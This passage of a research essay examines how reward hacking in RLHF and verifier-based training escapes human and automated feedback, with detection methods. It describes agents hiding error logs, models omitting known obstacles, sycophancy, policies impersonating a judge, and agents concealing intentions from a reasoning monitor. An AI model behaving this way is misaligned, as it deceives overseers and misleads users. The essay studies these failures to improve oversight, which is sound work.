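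According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real judges cannot check long texts either. The critics object that the paper never mentions this. Its appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, so a reader could hardly have guessed that the two sets of inputs differed.

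The human results still show that training against a reward that doesn't depend on truth can make a model more persuasive to people, since the evaluators approved about two thirds of the wrong answers even with the passage in front of them. But the evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect is much weaker than it first appeared. The contrast with true correctness is also less informative for the reading task, because it compares a reward based on the correct answer with one that lacks access to the passage, and so can't isolate the effect of annotators' mistakes.

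The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short too, and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the programming result is still the better evidence of the two, because its reward was based on running the programs and so measured part of what the researchers wanted.

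### Whether marking or correcting makes people read more closely

One argument for richer formats is that they change how people read. Someone choosing between two answers can stop at the first clear difference, while someone labelling sentences has to judge each one. Someone correcting an answer needs to know what it should say, so they may look it up.

Wen and colleagues asked evaluators only whether each output was correct, and they name finer-grained feedback as a question for later research. A direct test would give the same flawed responses to similar groups of annotators under the same time limit, vary only the format, and count the errors each group caught. Both Wu and colleagues and CH-Wang and colleagues compared formats, but they measured the quality of the models trained on each kind of feedback.

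Indirect evidence gives little reason to think that a format can catch errors the annotator does not see. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had to write a reason for each verdict, but they still approved wrong answers. The study had no group that skipped the reasons, so writing them may still have helped a little. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators who marked passages as well as comparing answers took only 9% longer, which leaves little time for a second careful reading. The editors in *HelpSteer3* had an incentive to overlook serious faults, because they had to fix any they admitted.

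Time may matter more than format. A 5,000-token passage is about 3,700 words, which takes most people around a quarter of an hour to read, but the readers had three minutes. An annotator who also has to write a correction in those three minutes will read even less.

### Help for annotators

Developers can also change what annotators know. Wen and colleagues list several ways to help them, including splitting a task into parts, generating test cases, having a model write critiques and having models debate each other. They point out that most studies of such help, except Saunders and colleagues (2022), have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

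A model's critique can point out a fault that a person would have missed, but it can also miss the fault or invent one, even when the model has chosen the right response. An annotator who can't see an error is unlikely to notice that the critique missed it too. Even a good critique doesn't help if people ignore it, as many of the *HelpSteer3* editors did at first.

The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had not read the whole passage either, but they had other aids, including a tool that checked whether a quotation appeared in the text. Such a tool would expose invented quotations, but not genuine sentences quoted out of context. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model misled people in this way too. In one case, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer about a story's characters because the argument seemed to provide "the evidence needed".

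Those same annotators had no time limit, yet the policy trained on their judgements raised the false approval rate by 24 points, as much as the policy trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The reward model's input did not include the quotation checks or the passage, so it could not learn what the annotators had found with the extra time. The result therefore does not show that extra time is useless. Helping annotators can improve the policy only if the reward model also receives the evidence that changed their minds.

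Running a program catches errors more reliably than reading it, but only in the cases the tests cover. The trained model's programs passed the simple tests that people tend to write. Rewarding programs for passing all the benchmark's tests, which people wrote without a time limit, removed most of the problem.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) includes experiments that trained people to judge short stretches of play in a simple grid game the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. For one such assumption, the resulting data often failed to produce a reward that led to near-optimal play, at least partly because the randomly sampled pairs left out comparisons that the algorithm needed, which better judgement could not replace.

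Wen and colleagues also tried to bypass human judgement with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, a probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the model trained with RLHF, it did little better than guessing.

### What partial evidence can teach

Annotators don't see much of the work that a tool-using assistant does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF learns when annotators see only part of what happened. In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log the annotator reads.

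Let $s$ be what actually happened, $G(s)$ its true value and $O(s)$ the part that the annotator sees. From that part the annotator forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about what might have happened, and judges the average value of the possibilities. Standard RLHF assumes that the annotator saw everything, so it learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s'),$$

which is how good the behaviour looks.

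As an invented example, suppose the installation works half the time and a success is worth 5. A failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −4 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Never trying is worth 0. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the annotator thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried. To the annotator, a hidden failure therefore has an expected value of −1.

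An agent that reports its errors has a true and apparent average of 1.5. An agent that hides them appears to average 2 but really averages 0.5, so training favours hiding errors. The incentive disappears only if the annotator thinks a log with no reported errors is at least 50% likely to conceal a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The learned policy looks better to the annotator than the truly best policy does, and the annotator overestimates it more. They also define an opposite failure, *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, if annotators tend to assume that a silent log means the agent skipped a step, the agent learns to print long logs that the user doesn't want.

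"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that when RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to a truly optimal one, the preferred policy must show at least one of two failures relative to the optimal one. The first is deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better to the annotator partly because the annotator overestimates it more. The second is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real performance while making the annotator underestimate it less. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always look the same to the annotator. The result also applies to DPO.

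Knowing exactly what annotators believe helps only in some cases. Let $G'$ be a change to the true values that averages to zero under the annotator's beliefs, whatever the annotator sees:

$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G'(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every observation } o.$$

An annotator with values $G + G'$ would then make the same choices as one with values $G$, and no amount of data would be enough to tell them apart. This happens in the example with hidden errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so we cannot learn from the choices how much the annotator would mind the suppression. The example with long logs has no such ambiguity. The researchers simulated four versions of these two examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while a method given the annotator's beliefs found it in three, once by luck.

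The proofs concern comparisons, but the basic limit extends to the other formats, because any label, correction or critique depends on what the annotator sees and believes. If two courses of action look identical to the annotator, they will give both the same feedback in any format. A format can help only by changing what the annotator looks at, for example if having to correct a report leads them to open the files behind it.

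A reward model trained on the full record can learn that people approve of errors hidden from the annotator. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes training it on only the part the annotator saw. The model could then learn from visible errors that people dislike errors, and later apply this to the full record. The proposal is meant for cases where the model understands the visible part no better than the annotator does.

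Lang and colleagues suggest two other options. Annotators could examine everything in some cases and only part in others, since full examination is expensive. They could also ask the policy what it did, but nobody has a reliable way to make it answer truthfully.

### When a checker accepts wrong answers

The same problem arises when a program does the checking. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied training with a *verifier*, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each response. Their verifier accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones. If $p$ is the share of responses it accepts and $q$ is the share of those that are wrong, then

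$$\text{correctness} = p\,(1-q).$$

Training raises $p$, but correctness falls whenever $q$ grows fast enough to outweigh that gain. The process can reinforce itself, because wrong answers contribute more to each update as more of the accepted answers are wrong.

In one experiment, Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, had to use a table of rules to convert six digits into a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a "hint" with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always earned the reward. After 20 rounds of training, acceptance on test problems had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five runs.

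The researchers set up this exploit by training the model to copy the hint in some of its examples, and 39% of its answers were already wrong but accepted when reinforcement learning began. The experiment shows how completely a reward can hide a collapse in correctness, but not how often this would happen without a planted hint.

Their theoretical result is more general. The verifier gives the same rewards whether every response it accepts is correct or many are wrong, so training produces the same record of responses, scores and updates in both cases. A monitor that has only this record will raise the alarm equally often in both. No correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of correct answers. In one of their simulations, the probability of accepted errors rose despite gradient regularization, the method that Ackermann and colleagues found effective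 against accidental peaks in the reward.

This limit applies to guarantees that must hold whatever the right answers are, so a monitor that knows something about the task can do better. The study involved no human annotators, but the argument also applies to people who consistently approve a certain kind of error. Richer feedback would not expose those errors. A checker that reads only the last two digits could label them, correct them or explain what is wrong with them, but the first ten would still go unchecked.

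Moya and colleagues propose *auditing* some of the accepted responses, which means checking whether they are really correct. At each step, they estimate which change to the model would make audited errors more likely, then change the model in the opposite direction. They first remove the part of that change that would also affect overall acceptance, so that the correction doesn't also discourage right answers. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them, an average of 72 per run. Without the adjustment for acceptance, the method did about as well by the end but improved more slowly.

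These audits were always right, which is easy to arrange for a digit puzzle. Auditing an assistant's answers might take an expert with sources and plenty of time. But the result suggests another use for an annotation budget, since a few hours of expert checking may catch errors that no amount of detailed feedback from people who share a blind spot would reveal. Other sources of information about correctness may also help. Moya and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, which reports that training models through debate reduces reward hacking when the feedback comes from AI.

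### Obstacles that a report leaves out

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to add up a year's sales from 12 monthly files. One file is missing, and the agent reports the total of the other 11 as the total for the year. The report might read well and contain no other error.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The models' system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), calls these "known obstacles", so the models had the information. OpenAI had earlier scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that one reason was that the model sometimes failed to disclose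 accurately what it had or had not done. These findings don't show what caused the behaviour, so they are not evidence against any particular feedback format.

An annotator who reads only the sales report has no reason to label or correct anything. A criterion such as "mentions any missing data" would not help either, because the annotator cannot tell whether data was missing if the report does not mention it.

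Comparing whole responses can reveal an error that the annotator would otherwise miss. If a second report on the same task mentions that the March file was missing, the annotator learns that the first report left this out. In Lang and colleagues' model, people judge each log separately, so the model does not account for this effect. But the comparison helps only if the policy sometimes discloses the problem. If annotators prefer the report that looks complete, training will make disclosure rarer, and fewer pairs will contain the clue.

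A more dependable approach is to show annotators the log of the agent's actions, where the failed attempt to open the file would appear. They could then penalise the omission in any of the formats, if they had time to read the log. Logs can run to thousands of lines, so annotators would probably need a program or another model to find the failed steps. OpenAI instead reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. The instructions change what the agent reports and don't rely on annotators to notice what is missing.

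## What each format lets developers detect during and after training

A feedback format that fails to prevent an exploit can still leave evidence of it. Suppose annotators who enjoy compliments keep choosing flattering answers to the grout question. A policy trained on their choices will learn to flatter, and having the annotators write down their reasons may not change that. But a developer who reads "warm and friendly" in hundreds of those reasons can work out what the policy is learning, whereas a count of wins would show only that the annotators were pleased.

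### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 partly because much of the evidence in its favour was of that second kind. The company later published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed and describes the training and the tests.

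OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before launch, the offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts) generally looked good, including those of behaviour. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges its A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this test partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to produce. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk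 of sycophancy for some time but had no launch test for it. It launched the update because users had responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI knew what it had changed and that the new model was noticeably more sycophantic, but it was not certain of the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have combined to produce the shift. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Retraining the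 model without the thumbs reward would have tested the explanation more directly, but OpenAI reported no such experiment.

The company then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that behaviour problems could now block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain updates early.

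### Later checks and a stranger failure

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists reduced sycophancy among the model's improvements. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes the figures. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o 0.145, with lower scores being better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy directly as well as users' approval. The commentary welcomes the improvement but warns that training against one visible misbehaviour may only make it subtler. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for emotional reliance, which the company had been researching in May but had not yet made part of its launch process.

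Another faulty reward was easier to trace because it made the models use particular words more often, and people could count them. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their answers. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest. OpenAI found that one reward signal scored answers that mentioned creatures higher than similar answers that didn't, as Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports.

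The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI warned that later training can reinforce a rewarded tic, especially if developers reuse the model's outputs as preference data. Comparisons would do little to correct such a habit once both responses in most pairs had it. *Where the goblins came from* explains that OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees testing it in Codex noticed that it often mentioned goblins.

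Developers can't find flattery by searching for a single word, so they need more general methods to detect it, as they do for exploits that nobody has named yet.

### Watching the reward against an independent measure

During training, developers usually watch the average reward and the policy's drift from its reference model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that neither curve reveals reward hacking, since the reward is supposed to rise and the drift can stay within its limit. In their survey of reward hacking in large models, Wang and colleagues explain that drift adds up changes in token probabilities without regard to the tokens' meaning, so a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone while drifting very little.

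Developers therefore need a measure of quality that training does not optimise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests starting with a fixed set of responses with independent quality judgements, such as expert labels, and checking that the reward ranks them similarly. As training proceeds, developers repeat the check on new responses to the same tasks. If the average reward rises while its agreement with the independent judgements weakens, they no longer have grounds to trust it. Each check uses up some of those judgements. The guide also warns that real developers, unlike Gao, Schulman and Hilton in their experiment, rarely have an evaluator that is both cheap enough to consult throughout training and reliable enough to treat as the truth.

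Maths problems are an exception. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini family to convince a weaker AI judge that its solutions were right. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. The researchers kept the correct answers out of training and used them only to check the judge. They summarised its reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

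$$\text{MCC} = (a - b)\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{p\,(1-p)}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, $b$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, $c$ is the share of all answers that are right, and $p$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores about 0.

Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Its coefficient is 0.63. Later in training, 65 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 64 of those and 30 of the wrong ones. The approval rate has risen from 75% to 94%, which looks like progress, but the coefficient has dropped to 0.26.

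In the experiment, too, the reward rose while the judge's coefficient and the policy's accuracy fell. The reward also rose on new problems, so testing on them would not have exposed this without the correct answers. Tricks that fool a judge seem to carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does.

Anyone who read the policy's responses could have seen that it had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or another participant. These comments appeared in about 90% of its responses by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Developers could not have seen this change if the judge had returned only a score.

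Adding a critic trained to argue against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. The researchers had to keep critiques between 50 and 150 words because the critic learned in early trials to win by writing long ones.

### Separate curves for separate errors

Labels for each type of error let a developer plot several scores instead of one. In the question-answering experiment by Wu and colleagues, preference training made answers more factual but less relevant, which a single overall reward could not have shown. A developer can record the average score for each error type at regular intervals and look for one that falls while the total rises. The developer can then read the responses from that period to see whether the policy is exploiting the reward or only making a trade-off that the developer's weights allow.

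Even if every curve rises, the policy may be exploiting a fault that has no label, or exploiting one of the reward models that produce the curves. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Baker and colleagues that shows the danger of training against a monitor. In the study, a monitor that read coding agents' written reasoning caught more reward hacking than one that saw only their actions. Once training also optimised against the monitor, the agents learned to keep their intentions out of that reasoning and kept exploiting the tests.

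A developer could avoid this by keeping one error type out of the reward and using it only for monitoring, but that would leave the policy free to commit the error, as happened when Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward. It would be safer to split the human labels for every error type, using one part to train the reward models and the other to train separate models used only for monitoring. Both groups of models would still share any mistakes that the annotators made consistently.

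### Outliers in an information-bottleneck reward model

Developers can look for unusual responses even if they have only comparisons. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model that makes such responses easier to find. It compresses each response into a short vector $s$, of 128 or 256 numbers, and computes the reward $g(s)$ from that vector alone. Training minimises

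$$-\log \sigma\big(g(s_w) - g(s_l)\big) + \lambda \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(s \mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second penalizes the model for keeping information about the response, by pulling its vectors towards a standard bell curve that is the same for every response. Keeping a detail therefore lowers the total loss only if it helps predict which response people chose. This is the *information bottleneck*, and $\lambda$ sets how narrow it is.

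Detection then takes four steps:

1. Collect responses from the model before and after reinforcement learning, and compute their vectors.
2. Find the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the earlier model's vectors, and measure how far each later response lies from them: $d^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$.
3. Work out how often a response from the earlier model would lie that far away by chance, assuming that its vectors follow a bell curve in every direction.
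4. Flag the response if that probability is below 1%, and track the share of flagged responses as training continues.

The covariance matters because responses vary more in some directions than in others. If the earlier model's vectors typically vary by 1 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 is ordinary in the first and extreme in the second. Plain distance is the same for both shifts, and it did not separate hacked responses from normal ones. For vectors of 128 numbers, ordinary responses have an average $d^2$ of 128, and the 1% threshold is about 168.

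Miao and colleagues tested the method on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and prompts from 15 datasets. With an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4 judged a Llama 2 model's answers to be better when training stopped at that point than when it ran to the end or used the usual drift penalty. The researchers also used the share to help choose $\lambda$, since the share rose late in training only when $\lambda$ was below 0.1.

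The new reward model also reduced the reward hacking it was built to detect. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the Llama 2 policy trained with it in 58.5% of cases and the policy trained with an ordinary reward model in 13.9%. The new model's policy also gave shorter answers. The researchers improved results further by subtracting a distance penalty from the reward. In those runs, a low share of outliers is weak evidence that the policy isn't reward hacking, because the penalty trained it to keep that share low.

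The method's main weakness is that it was tested on a narrow range of exploits. GPT-4 labelled which responses were hacked, and its instructions listed only severe repetition, needless refusals and straying off topic, all of which people can recognise at a glance. The experiments do not show whether the method would detect flattery or a persuasive falsehood. If annotators liked compliments, the bottleneck would keep information about compliments because they predict annotators' choices, and if the model already flattered people before reinforcement learning, flattery would look normal. A large share of outliers also shows only that responses have changed, so a policy that had greatly improved might produce many outliers too. Miao and colleagues plot the separation between hacked and other responses but do not report rates of missed hacks and false alarms.

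Outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, so a developer would have to train the specialized reward model. But it learns from the same comparisons, and the developer can train the policy with a different reward model and keep the specialized one for detection.

### Checking one format with another

Each feedback format gives developers different evidence of reward hacking, some of which disappears when annotators like the exploit. The table shows what would happen as a policy became more flattering.

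| Format | If annotators dislike flattery | If annotators enjoy it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Flattering answers lose more often | Flattering answers win more often |
| Segment labels | More passages marked as flattery | No marks |
| Corrections | More compliments deleted | Compliments left in |
| Written critiques | Complaints about tone | Praise for warmth, or nothing |

Comparisons have an advantage for detection because the winning and losing responses stay on file, so a developer can search them for a pattern the annotators never mentioned. But the developer has to know which pattern to look for, and somebody has to mark it in the responses.

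Developers who train on comparisons can therefore audit them by having other people label segments in a sample of the pairs, without telling the labelers which response won. Suppose they label 200 pairs. In 60 of these only the winner contains flattery, in 30 only the loser does, and in the rest both do or neither does. If flattery had no connection with winning, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 500 samples, so the comparisons are probably teaching the policy to flatter.

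The flattering answers might have won because they were also more accurate. An editor can help test whether the reward model has learned to favor compliments by deleting them from some winning answers and changing nothing else. If the scores of those answers fall, the reward model rewards compliments. Tiwari and colleagues used the same principle when they reworded solutions without changing the mathematics. Wang and colleagues describe an automated version, Evaluator Stress Tests, which checks during training whether changes in formatting affect the score more than damage to the content does.

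Developers can also check a model trained on specific criteria by judging its answers without those criteria. Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for supported claims, then found by comparing whole answers that it was padding them with irrelevant facts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that AI judges preferred a rubric-trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model when they did not. In both studies, the second check exposed an exploit that the training reward had missed, although AI judges did the checking.

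Some disagreement between formats is normal. Scores and choices differed for more than half of the pairs that Bansal and colleagues collected, and reward hacking was not the cause. Developers should therefore measure how often two formats agree on the starting model's responses before training, then check whether that rate changes during training.

The sample also has to be large enough to catch rare exploits. If an exploit occurs in 1% of responses, an auditor needs to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Auditors may also share the original annotators' false beliefs, so an audit for factual errors needs better-informed auditors as well as a different form for them to fill in.

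### Studies that combine or compare formats

Researchers have combined feedback formats for years, mostly to learn better rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes three approaches: using one format to initialise a reward model and another to refine it, adding a supplementary format to a main one, and merging several main formats. In one project it cites, users could choose to give demonstrations, comparisons or corrections. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) provides an interface for collecting feedback such as comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and descriptions of desirable features. For language models, *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues for pairing comparisons with separate scores for several qualities.

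Much of the experimental work uses simulated human feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) tests six kinds of feedback, all generated from an expert model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) addresses hacking directly by using preferences to repair a designer's badly specified reward, but it simulates those preferences from the true reward. Simulated annotators do not get tired, respond to flattery or hold false beliefs unless a researcher programs them to.

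No published experiment appears to have collected human feedback on the same responses in several formats, trained a policy on each and measured which exploits follow. The nearest is a pair of side experiments by Kenton and colleagues, again with an AI judge and maths problems. In the first, the judge chose the better of two solutions instead of judging one. The policy hacked this reward faster than a reward based on the same number of single judgements, although the researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing. The judge was choosing partly on grounds other than correctness. Kenton and colleagues describe the test as preliminary, but it fits the finding by Tripathi and colleagues that surface features sway AI judges more in direct comparisons.

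In the second setup, the policy had to write its solution in short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check. Accuracy peaked at a lower level than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the formatting rules took up capacity that the policy needed for the mathematics. The judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution, so the result is about layout and does not show what would happen if people labelled each step.
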